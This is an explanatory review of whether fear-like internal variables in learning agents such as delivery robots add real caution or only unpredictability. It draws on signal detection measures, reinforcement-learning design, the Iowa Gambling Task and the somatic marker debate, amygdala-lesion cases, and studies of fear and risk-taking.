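# Fear-like internal signals in learned agents: do they add caution or only unpredictability?

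## What is a fear-like signal in a machine, and how can caution be told apart from unpredictability?

A fear-like signal is a variable inside an artificial agent that rises with expected harm and changes how the agent learns or acts. Engineers have built such variables into robots and simulated learners since the 1990s, and researchers have more recently found internal patterns with a similar role in trained language models. "Fear" here describes what the variable does, without implying that the agent feels anything. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) define emotion states in AI in the same functional way in *Artificial Emotion*. It is unclear whether these signals make an agent's decisions safer or only make the agent quicker to raise an alarm and harder to predict.

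A delivery robot near a stairwell is a useful example. The Star's *South Korea administrative robot defunct after apparent suicide* (2024) reports that a robot carrying documents for the city council of Gumi, South Korea, fell down a two-metre staircase in June 2024 after witnesses saw it circling in one spot. Local journalists asked whether its work had been too hard, but the council had not yet found the cause.

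A similar robot might have one extra variable, f, which runs from 0 to 1. The robot computes f many times a second from its speed, the distance to the nearest drop and its record of near-falls. f is 0.05 in an empty corridor and rises to 0.6 two metres from an open stairwell. It is a fear-like signal only if some part of the robot's learning or movement depends on it.

### The learning agent

Most work on such signals uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The *agent* is the learner, here the robot's control program. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each situation. *Reward* is the number that the agent is trained to accumulate, for example +10 for a delivery, −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. *Value* is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, with a discount factor, γ, that sets how much less later rewards count.

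Learning runs on the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the value the agent expected and the reward plus new value it then found:

δ = reward + γ × (value of the new situation) − (value of the old situation)

Suppose the robot assigns a value of 10 to a stretch of corridor. It takes one step, receives a reward of −1, and arrives at a place it values at 4. With γ = 0.9, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −7.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot lowers the corridor's value by 0.74, to 9.26.

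In *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) surveyed 52 papers and found that they computed fear in several incompatible ways. Gadanho and Hallam derived it from collisions. Salichs and Malfaz used the worst value the agent had ever recorded for a situation. Moerland's earlier system simulated the next steps and defined fear as an anticipated negative temporal-difference error. In a robot near a stairwell, the collision signal would come too late to prevent the first fall. The worst-value signal would stay high at a staircase where the robot once fell, even after somebody fenced it off. Forward simulation could signal fear at a staircase the robot has never encountered, provided its model of the world includes drops.

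### Fear and anxiety

Psychologists often separate *fear*, a response to danger that is present, from *anxiety*, a response to danger that may or may not come. A robot with one wheel over the top step faces the first kind of danger, while one entering an unmapped wing of the building faces the second. Li and colleagues give a real example of the second kind, in which iCub robots with battery sensors drop some activities and move more carefully as the charge runs down, though no programmer labelled this an emotion.

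Researchers still disagree about how sharp the line is in people. Cornwell, Didier and colleagues (2025), in *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments*, scanned 220 adults who were waiting for an electric shock, an unpleasant picture and a matching sound. In some trials a countdown showed when these would arrive. In others the numbers came in random order and the wait lasted anywhere from 8.75 to 30 seconds. Both kinds of waiting engaged a shared brain circuit, but activity stayed raised through the uncertain waits and came in short bursts just before the certain shocks. Activity was statistically indistinguishable in two neighbouring regions that popular models give separate roles, one in brief responses and the other in sustained ones.

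In a machine, then, one variable could plausibly serve both functions, spiking at the edge and staying elevated throughout the unmapped wing. The spike stops the robot once, while the steady elevation changes everything it does in that wing, even where the floor is sound.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux objects that the word "fear" lumps conscious feelings together with bodily and behavioural responses. According to *The ecology of human fear*, he proposes calling the responses "threat-induced defensive reactions" instead. Everything a fear-like signal does in a machine belongs with these responses rather than with conscious feelings.

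### Where the signal can act

A designer can connect f to the rest of the agent at three points.

The signal can act through the reward. The robot then receives its ordinary reward plus an internal term, such as −5 × f at every step. Moerland and colleagues found only additive schemes of this sort. The term is an intrinsic penalty, which the agent computes itself rather than receiving from the environment. Over many runs, the value of the route past the stairwell gradually falls and the robot learns a lasting detour.

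The policy can receive f as an input alongside the camera image, so the robot can learn one set of habits for low f and another for high f. In the social robot Maggie, one of the systems in the survey, the fear variable became part of the robot's description of its situation when it switched on, and Maggie learned separate action values for that condition. The robot switches habits immediately, but the habits it has learned may not be careful. If the reward mostly favors speed, the policy may learn to hurry when f is high.

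The fear signal f can adjust a setting, such as the learning rate, the amount of random exploration, the discount factor, or the share of attention given to part of the scene. In a navigation system by Williams and colleagues, training produced an internal node that responded to pain and novelty, slowed the robot and made it weigh local obstacles more heavily. The researchers labelled the node "fear" only afterwards. Von Haugwitz and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 minus fear, so that more fear means less weight on the future. At fear 0.1, a penalty three steps away keeps 73% of its weight (0.9 cubed). At fear 0.5, it keeps 12.5%. A robot built this way would give less weight to a staircase ahead as its "fear" rose, so a variable's label is poor evidence of what it does.

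The survey also lists systems in which emotion has no effect on the rest of the system and is at most displayed on a face or screen. These are not fear-like signals by the definition above.

### Measuring caution

*Caution* is readiness to treat a situation as dangerous and give up some reward to avoid harm. A robot that stops more often near stairs looks more cautious, but the extra stops could come from better detection or from a lower threshold for stopping. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes.

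Send the robot towards 100 open stairwells and 100 harmless dark doormats that look much the same to its sensor. The *hit rate* H is the share of stairwells at which it stops. The *false-alarm rate* F is the share of doormats at which it stops. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Two measures follow:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

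*Discrimination*, d', is how well the robot tells stairwells from doormats, regardless of its threshold for stopping. The *criterion*, c, is how much evidence of danger it needs before it stops. Zero is neutral, a positive c means the robot needs more evidence to stop, and a negative c means it needs less.

The five robots below are hypothetical. The first has no fear-like signal, and the other four are what it might become after an engineer adds one.

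| Robot | Stops at 100 stairwells | Stops at 100 doormats | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 30 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Better discrimination | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Lower criterion | 90 | 59 | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Added noise | 64 | 36 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Lower criterion and noise | 86 | 63 | 0.75 | −0.71 |

These four rows list the possible effects of a fear-like signal: better discrimination, a shifted criterion, added noise, or some mixture of these.

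The second and third robots both stop at 90 stairwells, so counting only falls would rate them equal, even though they differ in how often they stop at doormats. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the same criticism of research on human vigilance, which has long treated a falling detection rate as a sign of failing attention. False alarms rise if the observer has become worse at discriminating, but fall if the observer has only become stricter about what counts as a signal. If false alarms were already near zero, they have no room to fall, so the two explanations look alike.

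Accuracy can also mislead. On a test with 90 stairwells and 10 doormats, the original robot is right 70% of the time and the lower-criterion robot about 85%, though it is no better at telling stairwells from doormats. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, gives this reason for reporting d' and c beside the usual scores when steering a model that grades earthquake damage to buildings. Zhou also addresses the problem that z(H) is infinite when H = 1, as it is for a robot that stops at every stairwell. The standard correction adds half a case to the count of stops and one to the number of trials, for both stairwells and doormats, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101.

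### When a lower criterion is the right change

The third robot is not a failure. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that a protective response is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds the harm from responding divided by the harm from failing to respond to a real threat. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should run from any noise with more than a 1% chance of being a lion. At that threshold, 99 flights in 100 are false alarms, but the policy is still correct.

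How often danger occurs matters as much as the penalties for stopping and falling. Suppose the robot loses 1 unit for every stop and 100 for every fall, and one approach in ten leads to an open stairwell. Over 1,000 approaches, the original robot loses 3,340 units, the lower-criterion robot 1,621 and the better discriminator 1,180. Lowering the criterion therefore achieves most of the benefit of better detection. Now suppose only one approach in a hundred is dangerous. Over 10,000 approaches, the original loses 6,040 units and the lower-criterion robot 6,931, because its thousands of needless stops outweigh what it saves on falls. The better discriminator loses 2,080.

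Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the general calculation, which weighs the payoff of each outcome by how often it occurs. For bell-shaped evidence of equal spread, the cheapest criterion in the robot's case works out as

c* = (1/d') × ln[ (safe approaches / dangerous approaches) × (cost of a stop / (cost of a fall − cost of a stop)) ]

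If one approach in a hundred is dangerous, this gives exactly 0, the original robot's setting. If one in ten is dangerous, it gives about −2.3, far below even the third robot's setting. So if a fear-like signal "only" moved the criterion, we can't tell whether it improved safety without knowing how common danger is and how bad each kind of error is. Unlike better detection, though, moving the criterion cannot reduce misses without adding false alarms, as Lynn and colleagues point out.

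### Noise, predictability and transparency

The fourth robot has the same sensor as the original and, on average, the same criterion, but its criterion varies between approaches with a spread as large as that of the sensor evidence. Its measured d' still falls from 1.05 to 0.72. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* describes this effect in human experiments, where a fluctuating criterion produces varied responses to identical stimuli and makes the standard measures underestimate how well a person can discriminate. If d' drops after an engineer adds a fear-like signal, the cause could therefore be poorer sensor evidence or a fluctuating criterion. Replaying one sensor recording to the robot many times would help distinguish the two, because a robot with a poor sensor and a fixed criterion gives the same answer every time.

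Varied answers need not be random, either. Suppose f stays high for a day after a near-fall. The robot rolls over a doormat on Tuesday, nearly falls later that day, and stops in front of the same doormat on Wednesday. A cleaner who sees only the doormat would call that erratic, but a technician who can read f might forecast both days perfectly. *Predictability* is therefore how well an observer *with stated information* can forecast what the agent will do, and it can differ between observers of the same robot.

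*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines predictability for an agent that chooses whatever its internal model of the world rates best. The agent is weakly predictable in a new setting if its past behaviour lets an observer rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if it rules out all but one. In the paper's example, a medical system's record fits two different internal models. Once patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, treating is better under one model and not treating is better under the other, and the old data cannot show which model the system has, however much of it there is. The same problem could arise with the robot. If every stairwell in the test building has yellow tape across its top step, an f that responds to drops and an f that responds to tape produce identical records until the robot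 reaches a stairwell without tape.

Predictability also depends on what is being forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concerns forecasts of outcomes such as performance and safety. By that standard, the fourth robot is fairly predictable, since its manager can plan for about 36 needless stops per 100 doormats without knowing which doormats will trigger them.

Asking people how predictable a system seems is a weak substitute for testing how well they predict it. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, distinguish between uncertainty caused by having seen too little of a system and uncertainty caused by its inherent randomness. In their study, 200 people predicted the output of a program that classified the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt without changing how well people predicted it. Extra randomness made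 their predictions worse, but the program felt as predictable as before.

*Transparency*, a separate property, is how far people can see and correctly interpret the internal causes of an agent's behaviour. A robot that stops at every doorway for reasons nobody can find is predictable but opaque. If a robot instead draws a new criterion at random before each approach and logs the draw afterwards, people can see why it acted but still can't forecast what it will do in close cases. Li and colleagues hold that emotion-like variables improve transparency only when the system makes them observable, for example by logging and reporting them at the moment of decision. For the delivery robot, f would have to appear somewhere people can check it, and it would have to be the variable that actually triggers the stop.

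## Does emotion help people reason about risk?

One argument for giving an agent a fear-like signal is based on how people make decisions. In the early 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that people need emotion to make good decisions, and several machine designs have since borrowed the idea. His first evidence came from patients who had lost part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets.

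The best-known of them, called EVR, was chief accountant at a home-building firm. When he was 35, surgeons operated on a brain tumour and removed this area on both sides. *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* (Colombetti, 2008) retells what followed. EVR ignored his relatives' warnings, put all his money into a partnership with a man his company had fired, and went bankrupt. He lost one job after another, divorced, remarried a month later and divorced again. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, and he refused to part with six broken fans and five broken televisions. Yet he scored average or better on tests of intelligence and memory, and he gave sensible answers to questions about finance and moral problems.

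Patients like EVR reacted abnormally to emotional material but normally to neutral material. According to *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006), this led Damasio to suspect that the emotional change caused the bad decisions. He suggested that when a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, in the gut, muscles or sweat glands, and the brain links that reaction to the choice. When the person considers the same choice again, some of the reaction returns and counts against it, so the person fully analyses only the more promising options. Damasio called the returning reaction a *somatic marker*. It can be unconscious, and the brain can also simulate it without the body, through what he called an "as-if" loop. Moerland's anticipated negative temporal-difference error has a similar role in a machine.

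Colombetti points out that EVR had two quite different problems, and that Damasio's hypothesis conflates them. In the general version of the hypothesis, somatic markers are preferences, and a person without them can't settle on anything, which fits the hours EVR spent choosing restaurants. In the specific version, markers bring long-term consequences into a decision, and a person without them chooses short-term gains, which is a better fit for his business partnership.

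The general version gives a designer little reason to add a fear-like signal, because a reinforcement learner already ranks its actions by value. The specific version is more relevant to an agent that favors immediate reward, though its designer could raise the discount factor instead.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa tested the hypothesis with a card game. The player receives $2,000 in play money and draws from four decks, one card at a time, until told to stop after 100 cards. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty.

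| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In the first study (1994), 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B. Two years later, the same researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active, in seven patients and 12 healthy players. Both groups reacted after wins and losses, but only the healthy players also began to react before drawing, and more strongly before drawing from a bad deck.

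Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, then asked whether these reactions came before the players understood the game. They interrupted the game at intervals to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they knew and felt about it. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about card 50 and a clear idea by about card 80. Their anticipatory skin responses and shift towards the good decks began before the hunch. About 30% of the healthy players played well without ever reaching a clear idea, while half of the patients reached one and still played badly. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does, and that without them "overt knowledge may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior".

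That would be a strong argument for a fear-like signal, since an agent could avoid a danger before its model of the world could explain it. But the experiment had only ten healthy players, and their tendency to choose well before the hunch stage was not statistically significant. The experiment also did not manipulate skin responses, so it could show that these responses accompanied good choices but not that they caused them.

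### What did the players know?

One of the two questions in the 1997 experiment was "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such a broad question would miss much of what players knew, especially what they were still unsure of. They repeated the game with 40 students. Half answered the original questions. The other half rated each deck, named the one they would keep if they could keep only one, and estimated its average result, usual gain, and how often and how much it lost.

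The last three answers let the researchers calculate what a player should expect from a deck. Someone who says that deck A pays $100 per card but charges $250 on five cards in ten should expect $100 − 0.5 × $250 = −$25 per card. That player knows enough to avoid the deck, even without having done the calculation.

Maia and McClelland also changed what counted as a good choice, because the bad decks look attractive early on. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* lists a card order in which someone drawing only from deck A does not fall behind until the tenth card, and deck B pays out $800 before its first loss, on the ninth. A player who likes deck B after eight cards is following the evidence. The researchers therefore called a choice good if it came from one of the two decks that had done best for that player so far.

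Most players could identify a good deck at every round of questions, including the first, after 20 cards. They identified good decks more reliably than they chose them. Almost everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. One player who couldn't gave a good reason in words, and another seems to have been choosing at random. The detailed questions did not measurably change how people played. The students who got the original questions reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997, which suggests that the original wording had failed to reveal what players knew.

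Maia and McClelland concede that their experiment did not show that players *used* this knowledge when they drew a card. They also did not measure skin conductance or test patients. They argue only that we can explain how healthy people play without unconscious markers.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their theory had never depended on players being unaware of which decks were bad. Its central claim, they wrote, was that "emotion-related signals assist cognitive processes even when they are non-conscious". They also asked why, if conscious knowledge produces the skin responses, patients who know which decks are bad show none. Maia and McClelland had suggested that the patients' brain damage might cut the connections from knowledge to both action and the sweat glands. The injury would then cause both the bad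 choices and the missing skin response, and neither would cause the other.

Dunn and colleagues seem right that the reply retreated from the group's earlier emphasis on unconscious markers. The revised claim may still be true, but it is less useful to designers. The 1997 result was attractive because it suggested that people could be warned of a risk before they knew about it, and the game provides no good evidence of that.

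### What does the skin response track?

In the original game, the bad decks also have the larger wins and losses, so a player might sweat before drawing from them because more money is at stake. In 2002, Tomb and colleagues tested a version in which the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Ten cards from a good deck brought gains of $2,250 and losses of $1,500, while ten from a bad deck brought gains of $250 and losses of $1,000. Players chose the good decks more often and had larger skin responses before doing so.

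Damasio and his colleagues answered that the response might be a positive marker, since markers can be positive or negative, or a danger signal that conscious judgement overrode. Either is possible, but skin conductance doesn't show whether a response is positive or negative, and Maia and McClelland note that the Iowa group had found no other bodily measure that does. A designer who copied this signal and treated it as a warning would steer the agent away from the most profitable decks in Tomb's version of the task.

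Other laboratories disagree about when the response matters. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment by Crone and colleagues with 96 students, in which only the best-performing third reacted more strongly before drawing from bad decks. The middle third learned the game without this difference. Suzuki and colleagues found that reactions *after* a card were associated with faster learning, but reactions before it were not. Crone's group found the reverse.

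Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, pooled the results for healthy players. Across 15 studies with 1,147 people, anticipatory skin responses correlated with good play at r = 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores. The more direct test is whether people react more strongly before choosing from bad decks than from good ones. In eight studies with 678 people, that effect was r = 0.10, and the researchers found signs that null results had gone unpublished. Two experiments with 12 players each had reported effects above 0.7, while the effect in the largest study, with 445 players, was 0.09.

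More recent evidence is also unclear. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports two experiments with games in which the odds changed. In the first, skin conductance was higher after losses, as Damasio's theory predicts, but the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far the game had progressed. In the second, skin conductance was higher after gains.

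### Why do the patients choose badly?

The patients do play the original game badly, whatever their skin responses mean. One possible explanation is the order of the cards. Decks A and B start well, so a successful player has to learn to like them and then change their mind, which psychologists call *reversal learning*.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah first showed that patients with ventromedial damage could learn a simple rule normally but had trouble when it reversed. They then reordered the game's cards so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. Maia and McClelland report that the patients' overall performance on this version was indistinguishable from that of healthy players. Fellows and Farah conclude in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage* (2005) that a reversal problem largely explains the patients'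 difficulty. They also found that people with damage to the dorsolateral frontal lobe do badly at the game for some other reason. Bechara and colleagues accept that dorsolateral damage can lower scores by impairing working memory. A poor score alone is therefore not enough to show that a player has an emotional problem.

The temporal-difference rule shows how a player could have a fear-like signal and still fail to reverse. Suppose a learner starts by valuing deck B at $0 and has a learning rate of 0.1. Because each card is settled at once, the error is the card's result minus the deck's current value. Eight wins of $100 raise the value to $57. The ninth card, a net loss of $1,150, produces an error of −$1,207 and cuts the value to −$64. The learner would then need eight more wins from deck B to value it above $25, the average return per card from C or D. With a learning rate of 0.9, the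 same loss cuts the value to −$1,025, but two more wins bring it back above $25.

The second learner behaves rather like the patients. Bechara and colleagues say that patients leave a bad deck after a loss but return to it sooner and more often than healthy players. They cite a modelling study in which the patients' choices depended more on the latest outcome than on their whole history of outcomes. If an agent behaved this way, lowering its learning rate might be enough to correct it.

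Bechara and colleagues object that reversing a habit requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They add that some patients pass simpler reversal tests and still fail the card game. The second point is fair, but the first makes the hypothesis much broader. If any signal that stops a habit is a somatic marker, then the −1,207 error above is one too, and every reinforcement learner already has what Damasio says the patients lack.

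The Iowa group's explanation was that the patients have a "myopia for the future". Colombetti replies that the game can't test this, as do Maia and McClelland, because no draw leads to a delayed loss. Someone who cared only about the next card would also move from the bad decks to the good ones once the losses began to mount. The game therefore doesn't support the specific version of the hypothesis, about long-term consequences, that it was supposed to test. Colombetti suggests testing it with choices between a small reward now and a larger one later.

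The evidence also counts against the general version. The patients clearly have preferences, since they keep choosing A and B. People with damage to the amygdala, another region involved in emotion, lack skin responses even after wins and losses, but they too keep making choices. Two other studies tested people whose brains receive less feedback from the body. Patients with pure autonomic failure, a disorder that blunts bodily arousal, did better at the game than healthy people in one study, and patients with spinal cord damage did as well as healthy people in the other.

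A supporter of Damasio can answer that other bodily signals still reached the brain, or that the "as-if" loop replaced them. Colombetti objects that with so many possible sources of markers, no experiment could count against the general version of the hypothesis. Because a machine has no sweating skin, an engineer would copy the "as-if" loop, which the skin measurements don't test.

In 2006, Dunn and colleagues found reasonable evidence that the brain regions Damasio named are involved in decisions, and noted that other laboratories usually reproduce the basic pattern of play. But they judged that his account of how emotion guides those decisions needed more evidence "to remain tenable".

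### Rare, large losses

Healthy people often learn to avoid only deck A, though most of this debate assumes they learn to avoid both bad decks. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* describes an experiment with two simplified games, one with only decks of types A and C and the other with only B and D. Players learned to avoid deck A in the first game, as expected, but kept choosing deck B in the second despite its $1,250 loss. *Is the Clinical Version of the Iowa Gambling Task Relevant* describes the same pattern in the full game, where most healthy players choose B about as often as C and D.

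People seem to be influenced more by how often a deck loses than by how much it loses overall. *Recollecting Cross-Cultural Evidences* links this to a habit of staying with a deck after a gain and choosing at random after a loss. Deck B encourages that habit because nine in ten of its cards bring a gain with no loss. Healthy players also vary widely, and Bull, Tippett and Addis (2015), in *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*, note that the standard criteria class many of them as impaired. This weakens the comparison with patients. According to *Performance of healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* (2013), key assumptions behind that comparison are that healthy people come to prefer the good decks and that they all play in much the same way.

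Deck B also most resembles a catastrophe, with a long run of good results followed by one very large loss. A delivery robot might scrape a door frame on every second trip and fall down a staircase once in a thousand trips. A fear-like signal copied from these players would teach it to avoid the door frame and keep using the stairs. Nobody has shown that emotion causes the preference for deck B, but the healthy players had intact emotions and still preferred it. A designer who worries about rare disasters would therefore have to build in sensitivity to the size of a loss, and could not assume that human-like learning would supply it.

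### When emotion is costly

Damasio himself described a case in which a patient seemed better off without fear. The man, who had ventromedial damage, was driving on an icy road. Other drivers braked in panic on a patch of ice and skidded. He remembered not to brake and drove across safely.

*Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, a 2005 paper by Shiv, Loewenstein, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, tested the idea with money. Each participant started with $20 and decided 20 times whether to invest $1 on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50, so an invested dollar returned $1.25 on average. Investing every time was the best policy, with only about a 13% chance of ending with less than $20.

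The researchers compared 15 patients with damage to emotion-related areas, 19 healthy people and seven patients with damage elsewhere.

| Group | Rounds invested | Invested after a loss | Invested after a win | Average final amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion-related areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Healthy | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

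The final amounts exaggerate the difference. Given how often they invested, the three groups should have ended with about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00 on average, and the rest of the difference was luck. The investment rates are better evidence. All three groups began by investing often, but the two groups with intact emotion circuits grew more reluctant as the game went on, especially after losing, even though the result of one coin toss doesn't affect the next.

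Every round was identical, so in signal detection terms there was nothing to discriminate. Emotion could only shift people's decision criterion, and it made them too cautious. A fear-like signal that stays high after a loss could also make an agent too cautious in a setting where the loss carries no information.

The result depends on the payoffs, though. If tails had paid $1.50, an invested dollar would have returned only 75 cents on average. If each group had still invested as often as it did, the patients with damaged emotion circuits would have ended with about $15.80 on average and the healthy participants with about $17.10. Insensitivity to losses helps when risks are worth taking and hurts when they are not, so the experiment gives no general reason to leave a fear-like signal out of an agent.

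Shiv and colleagues also note that their participants knew the odds, whereas players of the Iowa Gambling Task had to discover them. The researchers leave open whether emotion helps in one case and hinders in the other. All 15 of the patients in their study had done poorly at the Iowa task, and Shiv told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that people with such damage typically lose their jobs and their friends.

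## Do fear and anxiety themselves make people safer?

The patients in the gambling studies had lost more than fear, so their troubles outside the laboratory don't show what fear in particular contributes. SM, who has damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, is a better case because she still feels other emotions and scores in the normal range on tests of intelligence, memory, language and perception. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes the researchers' attempts to frighten her when she was 44.

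### Living without fear

SM had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. When they took her to an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes and asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger ones, although an employee kept telling her they could bite. Somebody had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10, and she said she acted out of curiosity. Later she led a group of strangers through a haunted house and poked one of the costumed actors in the head, which frightened the actor. After watching scary films, she said that most people would probably find them frightening, so she knew what fear was.

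Outside these tests, attackers had held SM up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, she had nearly died in an act of domestic violence, and people had threatened to kill her more than once. Police reports support her account. Feinstein and colleagues say she has great difficulty noticing threats as they approach and learning to avoid dangerous situations. In signal detection terms, that suggests both poor discrimination and a high criterion, though nobody measured either. The pet shop visit is clearer evidence of a high criterion, because SM knew which snakes were dangerous and wanted to touch them anyway.

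She also lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, so some of this might have happened to anyone there. Patients with amygdala damage also differ. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* mentions another such patient who expresses a normal range of emotion, and reports that half of the known patients recognise fear in others normally. According to the Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett now considers the amygdala's role more complex than the early work with SM suggested. That dispute is mainly about anatomy, though, and SM keeps walking into danger whatever the cause of her fearlessness.

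The same kind of damage can look like an advantage when money is at stake. According to Caltech, De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs offered gambles to two patients with amygdala damage, including an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15. Most people refuse that bet, although it gains $2.50 on average, because they are *loss averse*, which means that losing a dollar matters more to them than winning one. Someone who gives losses twice the weight of gains would risk $15 only for an even chance of winning more than $30. The two patients showed no loss aversion and gambled much more often than people of the same age and education.

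Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, tested two patients whose amygdala had been destroyed on both sides by Urbach-Wiethe disease. These patients also gambled more than healthy people. But they still chose differently depending on whether an option was described as a gain or a loss, so they hadn't become purely rational gamblers. Human caution also doesn't depend entirely on the amygdala. *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* reports on a game where players had to decide whether to approach at the risk of getting caught. Damage to the hippocampus, a neighbouring region, changed how people responded to larger potential losses, while amygdala damage did not. The comparison involved only three patients and ten healthy players.

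### Where the fear comes from

Psychologists call an emotion *integral* when it comes from the decision itself and *incidental* when it carries over from something else. SM lacks an integral fear, that of the snake in front of her. A driver who slows down out of fear because the road is icy is acting on integral fear. If the same driver refuses a sensible investment because of a horror film the night before, the fear is incidental. *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking* (van Well, O'Doherty and van Winden, 2019) describes incidental feelings as "not normatively relevant" to a choice, meaning that they give no reason to choose differently.

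For example, suppose one in ten of the delivery robot's approaches leads to an open stairwell, and its fear variable, f, is high on 80% of those approaches and 20% of safe ones. A high f raises the probability of a stairwell from 10% to about 31% (0.08 / 0.26). If instead f is high on 40% of all approaches because the battery is low, the probability of a stairwell is 10% whether or not f is high. Stopping more often when f is high then only lowers the robot's criterion for stopping. A state carried over from an earlier situation is informative only if dangers cluster, as when a building with one broken railing is likely to be in poor repair elsewhere.

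Integral fear, which concerns the decision at hand, can still lead people to a less safe choice. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) discusses research on breast cancer screening, where people may fear the disease, the pain of the examination or the uncertainty about the result. These fears can bring a person to the clinic or keep her away, though staying away doesn't prevent the cancer.

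*Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* pools experiments that made people take a relevant risk more seriously. This changed their intentions and behaviour, but the direct effects were generally small. The largest effects, 0.98 standard deviations for intentions and 0.45 for behaviour, came when the experimenters also convinced people that a protective action would work and that they could carry it out.

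### Fear in healthy people

Most laboratory experiments study incidental fear. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic risk estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people, so unpleasant feelings in general can't explain the difference. Lerner and Keltner attributed it to how sure people feel about events and how much control they think they have, both of which anger increases and fear reduces.

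*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found the same contrast in a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Fear increased participants' estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, while anger reduced both.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, replicated three of the 2001 experiments with 780 people. They found the predicted pattern for optimism in general and for positive and ambiguous events, but not for negative events or for people's preferences between risky and safe options, the two results that matter most for caution.

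Wake and colleagues combined 136 effects from 68 samples totaling 9,544 participants. On average, more fear was associated with less risk-taking or higher risk estimates (r = 0.22). Individual effects ranged from r = −0.52, where more fear was associated with *more* risk-taking, to r = 0.84.

| Type of study | Number of effects | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers induced fear | 52 | 0.15 |
| Fear or anxiety as a trait, non-clinical groups | 65 | 0.16 |
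| Clinically anxious groups | 19 | 0.33 |
| Real rewards at stake | 42 | 0.30 |
| No real rewards at stake | 94 | 0.16 |
| Film clips used to induce fear | 6 | 0.08 |

Across 53 comparisons, studies with larger differences in reported fear did not reliably have larger differences in risk-taking. The type of danger may explain some of the variation in fear's effect. In an experiment by Kugler and colleagues that Wake and colleagues discuss, the financially safe option required a player to stop cooperating with someone else and risk the social consequences, so a fearful player could not avoid both the financial and the social risk.

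The modest average may be too high for incidental fear. Dong, Dreber and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking*, showed film clips to participants in an online experiment with 7,000 people and then offered them risky choices for real money. The clips strongly changed people's emotions, but no emotion changed their risk-taking compared with a control group. An r of 0.15 corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, and the film-clip average of 0.08 to about 0.16. Groups of around a thousand people should be large enough to detect either gap. Because the researchers also fixed a detailed analysis plan in advance, their result deserves more weight here than the average of many small experiments, though it covers only one kind of financial choice.

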